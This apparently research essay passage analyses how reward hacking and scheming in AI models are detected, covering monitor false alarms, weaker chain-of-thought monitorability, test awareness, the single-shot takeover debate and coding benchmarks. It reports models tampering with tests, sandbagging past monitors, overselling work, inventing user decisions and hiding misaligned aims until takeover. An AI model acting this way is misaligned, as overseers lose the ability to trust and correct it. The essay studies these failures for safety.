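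Even a monitor with good recall can produce mostly false alarms if hacks are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 90 percent of hacks and 5 percent of honest runs. The false-alarm rate is realistic, since *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) set its probes' threshold at 5 percent. METR found that o3 hacked in about 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST and 30 percent on RE-Bench. In 10,000 runs at each of these rates, the monitor would do as follows.

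| | 0.7% of runs are hacks | 30% of runs are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 70 | 3,000 |
| Hacks flagged | 63 | 2,700 |
| Honest runs flagged | about 497 | 350 |
| Total flags | about 560 | 3,050 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 89% |

A developer who tried this monitor on an early failure, when the failure was still rare, would find that nearly nine in ten flags were wrong and might abandon the monitor. If the behaviour later became common, nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. A tool can therefore fail on the precursor and work on the later failure, even though the new failure should be harder to detect under the criterion. People reading transcripts can also do better on the later failure, for a different reason. Raters often reward flattery, but a programmer needs no special tool to understand o3's comment calling its own method a "cheating route".

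A monitor whose flags are usually wrong can still save work. In the left-hand column, a reviewer who reads the 560 flagged runs instead of all 10,000 will see 63 of the 70 hacks. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the response to a flag takes little effort, such as asking the model to try again.

Combining detectors does not necessarily solve the problem. In the study that compared detectors on code, every detector flagged the same 3.5 percent of honest runs. If 0.7 percent of runs are hacks, only about 17 percent of unanimous flags would be correct, even if they caught every hack. For half of its flags to be correct at that frequency, the monitor in the table would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6 percent instead of 5 percent.

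Rare hacks also make it hard to compare models. In the left-hand column the monitor flags 5.6 percent of runs, eight times the true rate of hacking. Evaluators can correct for this with the formula

true rate = (share of runs flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

which gives (5.6 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 0.7 percent. But suppose that the monitor's false-alarm rate on the next model's honest work is 6 percent and the evaluators still assume 5. They would then estimate a hacking rate of 1.9 percent and report that hacking had nearly tripled, when it had not changed. At a true rate of 30 percent, the same mistake would raise the estimate by less than one point.

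Such a mistake is easy to make, because developers set a probe's false-alarm rate on one collection of examples and then use the probe on others. People also disagree about what counts as a hack. METR found that agents on one task often wrote code to read an answer file that they wrongly believed existed. It counted these attempts as reward hacking, since earlier training might have taught the habit, but acknowledged that looking for answers that aren't there may not be cheating. Ignoring these attempts would lower a monitor's recall under METR's definition but reduce its false alarms under a narrower one.

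### A less revealing chain of thought

A monitor can also get worse at catching a failure that hasn't changed. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's monitorability had fallen. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the model's chain of thought contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

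According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks.

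OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card also reports a decrease on the company's standard monitorability evaluations, so the decline is probably not just a result of those instructions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

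OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour would explain this, but so would a drop in the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches from, say, 90 percent to 45 percent. There is no evidence of so large a drop, and OpenAI's monitors also read actions, which remain visible when the reasoning is uninformative. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. Still, comparing the number of flags is fair only if the monitor catches about the same share of each model's misbehaviour.

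The detection criterion works badly in this case. If Sol and Astra tampered with a test in exactly the same way, but only Sol wrote about it, a chain-of-thought monitor might catch Sol and miss Astra. Astra's tampering would then count as new, although the act and perhaps its cause were the same. OpenAI draws a more practical lesson, that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

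### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also have trouble measuring how often a model misbehaves if the model can tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

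Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because the question tells the model to look for signs of a test. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. Models sometimes mention being tested without being asked, however. While Anthropic was training Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

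The absence of remarks about being tested doesn't show that a model was unaware of the test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw very few such remarks in their experiments but think the models were probably sometimes aware of being tested without writing it down. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from remarking that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to elicit such behavior.

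If a model recognises tests, its measured hacking rate could be far lower than its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model hacks in 7 percent of the tasks it takes to be real, never hacks when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Evaluators would measure a rate of 0.7 percent. Running more tests would make that figure more precise without bringing it any closer to 7 percent. A low rate on recognisable tests therefore shows only that the model rarely hacks in tests of that kind. To apply the figure to ordinary use, evaluators would need evidence that the model behaves the same way there.

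Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate. A model may behave worse if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The Claude model that decoded BrowseComp's answer key had first recognised the benchmark. METR similarly considered whether o3 hacked its tasks because it treated them as games in which unusual solutions were welcome. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs. But METR expected the model to find the story contrived, so the result does not rule out this explanation.

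The detection criterion compares what a tool finds in earlier and later failures. Even if the tool is unchanged, this comparison is less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A test might catch a failure in a model too weak to recognise the test, then miss the same failure in that model's successor.

### Rates in real use

Researchers can avoid some of this by studying real work. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of about 8,600 coding sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own staff's use. Transluce looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by disabling tests or merging code without a required review. In overselling, an agent tells the user that the work is more complete or better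 tested than the evidence supports.

In one of the overselling cases, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken. The agent used it sixteen times, received an empty reply each time, and then recorded a dozen product decisions as if the user had made them.

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788. The rates in its own sessions were 0.0 and 0.1 percent. Many coding sessions have no review process to evade, and one SWE-chat user, whose sessions contained detailed rules about code review, accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. The difference in rates therefore does not show that Transluce's staff used better-behaved agents. Different models also handled different tasks, so Transluce warns against using the data to rank the models.

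A person could have found these cases by reading the transcripts, but reading thousands by hand would take a very long time. Whether earlier tools could detect these failures therefore depends on whether we count human reading as a tool when nobody has time to do enough of it. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 as its judge, and during development it had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict to reduce false alarms. This precaution makes sense when the behaviour is so rare, because if 1.9 percent of sessions contained it, only about a quarter of the flags from the monitor in the earlier example would be correct.

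The published rates may also be too low. Transluce called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered without seeing the rest of the code. Its judges also found omissions harder to catch than false statements. For example, a judge had to check the entire transcript to establish that an agent had called its work ready without starting a required review.

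## What makes a warning usable

Transluce's figures show how often coding agents oversell their work, but not what that behaviour might lead to. An agent that calls unfinished work ready may never be more than a nuisance. It may also be an early version of an agent that hides sabotage from the people who check it. A mild failure that shares something relevant with a later, more serious one is a precursor, and developers can use it as a warning only if four conditions hold:

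- Someone notices the precursor while it is still mild.
- They read it as a sign of the later failure, not as an isolated fault.
- A remedy developed on the precursor also works on the later failure.
- They have time to apply the remedy before the later failure occurs.

OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was off in GPT-4o but did not flag sycophancy, so they met the first condition but not the second. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge knew that wind had destroyed earlier bridges but no longer saw this as a warning.

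Even a promising precursor can easily fail to provide a usable warning. If it has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the four conditions, given that it has met the ones before, its chance of meeting all four is only 41 percent.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which began in 1979 and grades an event at a reactor by the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC calls an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. For equipment that was broken for a while without causing an accident, analysts use the increase in the probability of core damage over that period.

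Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. Both things have happened, so analysts give them a probability of one. If, to use invented numbers, the second generator fails one time in 20, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the probability of core damage is 1/20 × 1/10, or one in 200. The event is a significant precursor even if the second generator started at once and nobody outside the plant noticed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC put the probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

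This method helps with the second condition because it grades a warning by what it could have led to rather than by the damage it did. A developer could try something similar. Suppose an agent disables a test to get faulty code approved, leaving only two checks, a human review and a monitor. If each independently misses one such case in ten, one in 100 gets past both.

But the two checks may not be independent. If the monitor misses half the cases that the reviewer misses, one case in 20 gets through. Nuclear analysts also allow for shared causes, such as a flood that disables two pumps, but their equipment doesn't look for ways around safeguards, as an AI might. They also know what they are trying to prevent and many of the ways it could happen. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail how test tampering could lead to a catastrophe. A reactor also changes little in the year after a near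 miss, whereas an AI company may have replaced its model by then.

A warning can also meet all four conditions and still fail to prevent an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at low power, so the core was not damaged. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported in 1979 that an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned colleagues more than a year before the accident that the same event at full power could have damaged the fuel. He wanted operators to have clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open there, the operators also cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

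### How much time a warning gives

The engineer's colleagues had more than a year to act, on a type of reactor that was not changing. AI developers have to finish a remedy while the models improve. METR measures this improvement with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for it. If the horizon doubles every D months, and someone notices a failure at tasks of length h that becomes dangerous at tasks of length H, then

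lead time = D × log₂(H/h)

Suppose someone notices a failure in models that can do one-hour tasks, and it becomes dangerous in models that can do sixteen-hour tasks. Task length doubles four times between the two. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which gives a lead time of just under 12 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months, which gives 16 months. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, used a slower rate, with task length quadrupling every year, which gives 24 months.

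The sixteen-hour threshold is illustrative, since nobody knows at what task length a given failure becomes dangerous. The lead times are the same for any sixteenfold increase in task length, such as from ten hours to 160. The last two columns of the table show how early someone has to notice the failure for a remedy to be ready in time.

| Doubling time | Lead time from one-hour to sixteen-hour tasks | Latest point to notice, if the remedy takes 6 months | Latest point to notice, if the remedy takes 18 months |
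|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11.7 months | 3.9-hour tasks | 13-minute tasks |
| 4 months | 16 months | 5.7-hour tasks | 42-minute tasks |
| 6 months | 24 months | 8-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks |

If someone notices the failure at one-hour tasks, a remedy that takes six months is ready in time at all three rates. A remedy that takes 18 months is two months late at the four-month rate and more than six months late at the 89-day rate. Moving a grader out of a model's reach probably takes months at most. Researchers have been trying to read models' aims from their internal activity for far longer than 18 months, and they still can't do it reliably.

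Noticing a failure late leaves less time to remedy it. A failure may first occur at one-hour tasks but be too rare, or succeed too seldom, for anyone to notice until models can do four-hour tasks. By then, two of the four doublings have passed. At the 89-day rate, the other two take just under six months, so even the six-month remedy would be slightly late.

The doubling time may also shrink if AI systems speed up AI research. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all four would take seven and a half months instead of 16. AI systems might also speed up work on remedies. Barak expects people working with AI to get better at both defence and safety research as the models improve. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not answer the most thoughtful plans for having AI systems do alignment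 research, although he grants that hardly anyone had published such a plan. Aaron Scher replied that this amounts to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, though after some thought he considered the idea only moderately crazy.

### Many attempts or one

Barak's non-review and Shlegeris's review both concern *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their argument relies on the single-shot premise, the claim that alignment must work the first time an AI could succeed in taking over. They call the period when AI systems are too weak to take over "Before" and the period when they could succeed "After", and they hold that developers can learn from their mistakes only in "Before".

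Barak thinks this division is too sharp. He expects models to improve gradually and companies to give them gradually longer and more responsible tasks. If developers have seen failures A₁ to Aₙ, they only have to generalise to Aₙ₊₁, which will resemble the earlier ones. A tendency to pursue goals covertly would show up, imperfectly hidden, before any model was able to take over, and would do increasing amounts of harm. Barak does not expect developers to succeed by default, but he thinks that if they fail, they will have missed many chances to get it right.

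This position depends mainly on the behaviour criterion, because people must be able to recognise later failures as similar to earlier ones. It also requires the mechanism behind the failures to stay partly the same. Barak expects lessons to carry over if dangerous systems are scaled-up versions of current models. He argues that if dangerous systems require a completely different approach, we should expect them later and worry less about current methods. One commenter answered that both approaches could lead to dangerous systems, and that a change of approach could come at any time.

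Yudkowsky replied that continuous movement from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them". The book's online supplement explains why with a story about a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but this would be a poor test because he knows the townspeople can still overpower him. Likewise, a weak AI under test has no realistic chance of taking over, while a strong one does. This is an argument from the mechanism criterion, because one cause of the later failure is a real opportunity to win, which no safe test can include.

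Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem with spaceflight. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky also argues that a project can allow only one attempt even if its parts allow many. A running shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as it likes, but it usually goes bankrupt only once. By this reasoning, Barak's many recoverable failures do not make the whole project recoverable.

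In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a failure cut off the means of repair. NASA had designed the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates on Mars. In 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further update could reach the lander. Iterative deployment needs a similar channel, since developers must be able to retrain or shut down a model that fails. A failure that damages this channel does harm beyond its immediate effects, because it prevents developers from repairing the next failure.

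Spaceflight offers evidence for both sides, though. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before NASA lost contact with it. Barak complains that the book describes reactor and spacecraft accidents but not the many reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came home. In those cases too, engineers had generalised correctly from tests that never quite matched the real conditions.

Another commenter accepted that the two periods differ but replied that they might be alike in the ways that matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Showing that two settings differ doesn't show that a remedy will fail in the second unless the difference affects what makes the remedy work. One of the first commenters on *Irretrievability* made the related point that the dispute is quantitative. Both sides accept that there is a first critical attempt and that earlier experience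 helps, but they disagree about how much of that experience carries over, and the essay doesn't settle this.

The answer probably depends on the remedy. Keeping the answer key on a separate machine stops any model that can't break into that machine, whether or not the model would otherwise take the key. Training a model until it stops taking the key in tests works only if the model behaves the same way when it has a real opportunity. Bob's story is a strong objection to relying on training but a weak one to using a separate machine, although a model skilled enough at hacking would defeat that remedy too.

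Whether precursors share their weaknesses matters more than how many there are. If each has the 41 percent chance from earlier of giving a usable warning, and one such warning is enough, five independent precursors would give a 93 percent chance of at least one. But the third condition may hold for all five or for none, because remedies developed Before either work After or do not. With the same 80 percent chance for that condition, the chance of a usable warning from five precursors falls to 78 percent, and it can never exceed 80 percent however many appear. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the shared chance far lower than 80 percent. If it were 10 percent, ten precursors and a hundred would both give about a 10 percent chance of a usable warning.

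Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, asked Barak for examples of failures that would come before the first unrecoverable one and be similar enough to help prevent it. He said he would be persuaded that developers will have several chances if an AI schemed against the company that made it, took over its data centre or won its leaders' trust, and caused further trouble before someone caught it. He did not expect such incidents, because he thought progress would be too fast, even if fairly continuous. Barak replied that he expected slower progress, with several companies releasing models in quick succession and each model differing only modestly from the last.

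### What has to be continuous

Jan Kulveit argued in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that many disagreements about AI safety come from different assumptions about whether things change smoothly or in jumps. The assumption can apply to several things, and evidence that one changes smoothly need not show that the others do. Barak's evidence is mostly about capabilities, which have grown steadily by measures such as METR's, but his conclusion also depends on model misbehavior changing smoothly.

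A developer who had watched only the smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' highway experiment would have had no warning that larger ones would park the car. But a developer who had tested the early o3 snapshot in Højmark and colleagues' study would have had some warning of how closely the late snapshot would follow its supposed grader.

Harm can also increase suddenly when the underlying risk does not. One commenter told Barak that under current safety methods, the probability of failure changes gradually but its severity can jump. Suppose each new generation of models has a 5 percent chance of a failure that nobody can recover from, and otherwise does no serious harm. The chance that ten generations in a row succeed would be about 60 percent, and the first nine successes would look the same whether the tenth generation succeeded or failed. Barak's view holds only if smaller, related failures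 happen before these large ones.

### When models can hide

The first condition is harder to meet if a model has a reason to hide its failures. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a pessimistic case in reply to Barak, in which models above capability level X can reliably hide their aims and wait, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, only in models below X, but their remedies would have to work up to Y.

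The models just below X would be the most informative, but researchers would often fail to catch them scheming. If scheming seemed to disappear after a change in training, nobody could be sure whether the change had removed it or made the model slightly better at hiding it. Models that cannot hide scheming may also differ in important ways from those that can. Greenblatt suggested ways around this, such as training models whose goals conflict, so that they have less reason to wait for one another. He called the case relatively pessimistic but not implausible. The case depends on the detection criterion, since the behaviour and its cause could both stay the same while the evidence disappeared.

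Barak doubted that models would hide so well, because they are not perfect at anything else. Suppose that copies of a model have 10,000 opportunities to give themselves away and hide successfully 99.9 percent of the time. They would slip about ten times on average, and if the opportunities are independent, the chance of no slips is roughly one in 22,000. But the copies share their training, so they may all slip in the same rare situation or not at all. The slips may also be hard to recognise, since a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms for each slip.

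A model might also wait because acting too early would make it less likely to succeed. One commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which acts only when the estimate reaches 23 percent. Its developers would see nothing wrong for 22 days. They could try to provoke an early attempt by tricking the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. It would then act on day 18, when its actual chance of success would be 18 percent. The developers would get their warning, but they would still have to find a remedy that worked when the AI's chances were better.

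Developers can miss a warning when they scale up in large steps, just as they can when a model hides its bad behaviour. Shlegeris expects developers to test a new way of scaling up a model with gradually increasing amounts of computing power, which should expose problems along the way. Vaniver, a commenter on Shlegeris's review, replied with an example in which each run uses ten times as many chips as the last. If bad behaviour first appears at 40,000 chips, a developer who goes from 20,000 to 200,000 may jump from a model too weak to misbehave to one that can hide its misbehaviour.

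Suppose the behaviour is visible only between 40,000 and 80,000 chips, a twofold range, and each run is s times the size of the last. If the run sizes are otherwise arbitrary, the chance that one falls in the range is log 2 ÷ log s, up to a maximum of one. This is 30 percent for tenfold steps and 50 percent for fourfold steps. With twofold steps, a run is certain to fall in the range. Vaniver asked how anyone could be confident that steps of two are small enough, but that depends on the width of the range, which developers would not know in advance.

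Developers can also hide a failure by trying to remove it. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming disagreed with him about what failure would look like. The co-author expected the observed rate of misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and companies train them harder against it, and this would look like progress. Companies also have commercial reasons to train against the misbehaviour they can observe and leave its cause alone. Another commenter described a cycle in which a company neglects a problem until it hurts the product, partly fixes it, and then scales up a model whose remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect.

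This objection combines the detection and mechanism criteria. If the cause remains after the behaviour stops, the danger persists but the developer no longer has the behaviour as a warning. OpenAI's penalised model, which hid its plans and kept hacking, is a small example. A falling rate is sometimes good news, so developers need a way to tell the two cases apart. Anthropic has outlined an approach for early systems with expert-level skills in which developers would audit a model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel, and respond to signs of misalignment. This helps to the extent that the methods have different blind spots, since five audits that all relied on the model's written reasoning would miss much the same things.

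### Worlds where iteration fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argued that if people can see the problems with AI and correct them one after another, humanity will probably survive anyway. He concluded that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the worlds where this process fails. It could fail because of a sudden leap in capability or a deceptive model, or simply because people don't know what to look for. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, receive a design that works, and never think to ask whether it also makes bombs easy to build.

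His argument relies on the detection criterion, and the fusion example also relies on the prediction criterion, since a good theory would suggest the missing question. But the argument divides possible worlds too neatly into those where iteration works and those where it fails. A partial fix can reduce risk in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two kinds of world are equally likely, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent where iteration works and 80 percent where it fails. Halving the risk in the first kind lowers the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points, and so does reducing it from 80 to 75 percent in the second. The better use of a researcher's time depends on how hard each reduction would be, and visible problems are usually easier to work on.

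Partial fixes can also give researchers more time to finish a remedy. At a four-month doubling time, a safeguard that holds until models can do 32-hour tasks instead of 16-hour ones adds four months. The 18-month remedy in the earlier example, which was two months late, would then be ready in time. But the safeguard would do harm if the company stopped work on the remedy because the safeguard appeared to work.

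### What each criterion contributes

The four criteria for novelty help with different conditions.

| Criterion | Noticing the precursor | Reading it as a sign | Knowing that the remedy will work later | Having time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tells people which act to look for | Suggests a link, but similar acts can have different causes | Weak evidence | A rising rate gives notice, unless behaviour jumps |
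| Mechanism | Little help | Links failures that look different | The best evidence | No direct help |
| Prediction | Tells people where to look | Describes the later failure in advance | Helps if the theory identifies the cause | Gives conditions but rarely dates |
| Detection | Decides whether anyone sees it | Little help | Needed to check that the remedy worked | Earlier detection leaves more time |

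A failure can therefore resemble an earlier one enough to be easy to recognise, yet differ in a way that makes the earlier remedy useless. GPT-5-mini's loop looked like the boat's. Better reward shaping could have fixed the boat's behaviour, but it would not have trained GPT-5-mini out of its loop, because GPT-5-mini was not learning from the rewards.

In Denison and colleagues' model, a remedy for flattery also reduced test tampering, a more serious failure. Because the two behaviours look different, a developer who compared only the behaviour might not treat flattery as a warning about test tampering.

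The most direct test of the third condition is to apply the rule based on interventions and check whether one change reduces both failures. Developers can do this for any two failures they can safely produce, but not for a takeover, and Barak's argument does not refute that part of the single-shot premise. They can still develop a remedy on one model, try it on the next few, and see how quickly it stops working.

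## Whether fixes carried over to later models

Anthropic had a chance to check whether fixes for special-casing carried over to later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes special-cased, meaning it wrote the expected results into its code instead of making the code work, and the company has since released several generations of Claude. If later models stopped special-casing and didn't take up a similar trick, developers probably learned something general from the early failure.

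The next models did improve. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if a correct function would return 2, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. A program that follows the description cannot pass, so a model's pass rate on these tasks is its cheating rate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's models improved less from one to the next.

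Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of the harder tasks. These came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in public software, and contained tests that contradicted each other. When Claude models cheated on these tasks, they mostly edited the tests, though the instructions forbade it. Zhong and colleagues compared finished models, so their results cannot show which change in Anthropic's training produced the improvement. The improvement seemed to continue for a while, since Thaman saw no exploits by Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 on his standard tasks.

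### Later results for Claude and GPT models

In early 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. According to Rogero, the model tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts, using elaborate methods to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

In June, Cursor, which makes a coding agent and trains its own model, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 passed SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark uses bugs that someone has already fixed, so the fix is often on the web or in the project's saved history. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an auditing model read 731 attempts without knowing which had passed, and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the history and restricted access to the web, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1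 to 73.0 percent.

These figures suggest that most of the copying was unnecessary. If 63 percent of the successes came from retrieval, retrieval produced about 55 of the 87 points, yet the score fell by only 14, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Whether looking up a fix is cheating also depends on the task. Programmers routinely do it, and Jain accepts that some evaluations deliberately allow it.

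In the same month, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. On one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference equals a year and a half of progress. Hacking can therefore distort the measurements developers would use to estimate how much time they have after a warning.

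Some models looked much better by the end of the year. In December, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 reward-hacking scenarios. Fakti.bg reports hacking rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

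One failure in 25 would already be 4 percent, so Gray Swan must have run each scenario several times or given partial scores. Repeated runs make the rate for each scenario more precise, but 25 scenarios can cover only a limited range of loopholes. The news reports do not describe the scenarios, so it is hard to know whether they resemble the tasks on which Opus 4.6 and Sol hacked. To show that a company's remedy worked, Gray Swan would also need to run an earlier and a later model from that company on the same scenarios.

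| Model | Test | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ImpossibleBench, contradictory SWE-bench tests | 50% | Passes on impossible tasks |
| GPT-5 | ImpossibleBench, contradictory SWE-bench tests | 54% | Passes on impossible tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early MirrorCode | About 80% | Attempts to hack, whether or not they worked |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro, Cursor | Under 1 point | Points lost without the history and the web |
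| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro, Cursor | 14.1 points | Points lost without the history and the web |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan's scenarios | 4.1% | Reward hacking |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan's scenarios | 0.8% | Reward hacking |

These results don't form a single trend, because they come from four tests that count different things. Opus 4.6, for example, tried to hack most of the time on MirrorCode but gained almost nothing from the history and the web on SWE-bench Pro.

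OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to circumvent controls, or to take other misaligned and potentially destructive actions, in realistic browsing and office settings. But METR had taken Sol's fairly open misbehavior as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. It wrote in its report on Sol that if later models misbehaved much less, it would worry that they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

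Astra's less revealing chain of thought makes this worry more serious. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the matter, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### Why the benchmarks disagree about abler models

Three groups measured different things and got different results. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheat more, though the newer Claude models were an exception. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that more capable models hack less. Cursor found that newer Claude models hack far more than older ones, but saw no such increase in GPT models.

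SpecBench contains 30 large programming tasks, from a short program that reads a data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but hidden tests use several features at once. For example, the visible tests in the database task check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test might require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap.

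Nearly all models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Some of this gap clearly came from hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. But a gap can also appear when an agent honestly builds two features and fails to make them work together. A correct program would pass both sets of tests, as Zhao and colleagues rightly say, but failing the hidden set does not show that the agent gamed the visible one. More capable models make fewer ordinary engineering mistakes, so their gaps would shrink even if they were just as likely to cheat.

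Suppose two models both try to cheat on half the tasks they cannot solve. The weaker model solves 40 percent of ordinary tasks honestly, and 40 percent of its attempts to cheat succeed. For the stronger model, the figures are 80 and 90 percent. The three methods would give the following results.

| Method | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on impossible tasks (ImpossibleBench) | 20% | 45% |
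| Points gained by cheating on ordinary tasks (Cursor) | 12 | 9 |
| Gap between visible and hidden tests, if all work passes the visible ones (SpecBench) | 60 points | 20 points |

The stronger model looks more than twice as bad on ImpossibleBench and three times as good on SpecBench, although both models have the same tendency to cheat. It does slightly better on Cursor's method because it has fewer failures that cheating could turn into successes.

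Cursor's actual results for Claude went in the opposite direction, so better honest skill cannot explain them. The last column below shows the points each model gained from the history and the web as a share of the points it was missing without them. The scores are from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with each model at its highest listed effort.

| Model | Score with restrictions | Score without restrictions | Share of failures turned into passes |
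|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 76.3% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 77.8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 22% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 71.6% | 79.2% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.0% | 91.2% | 51% |

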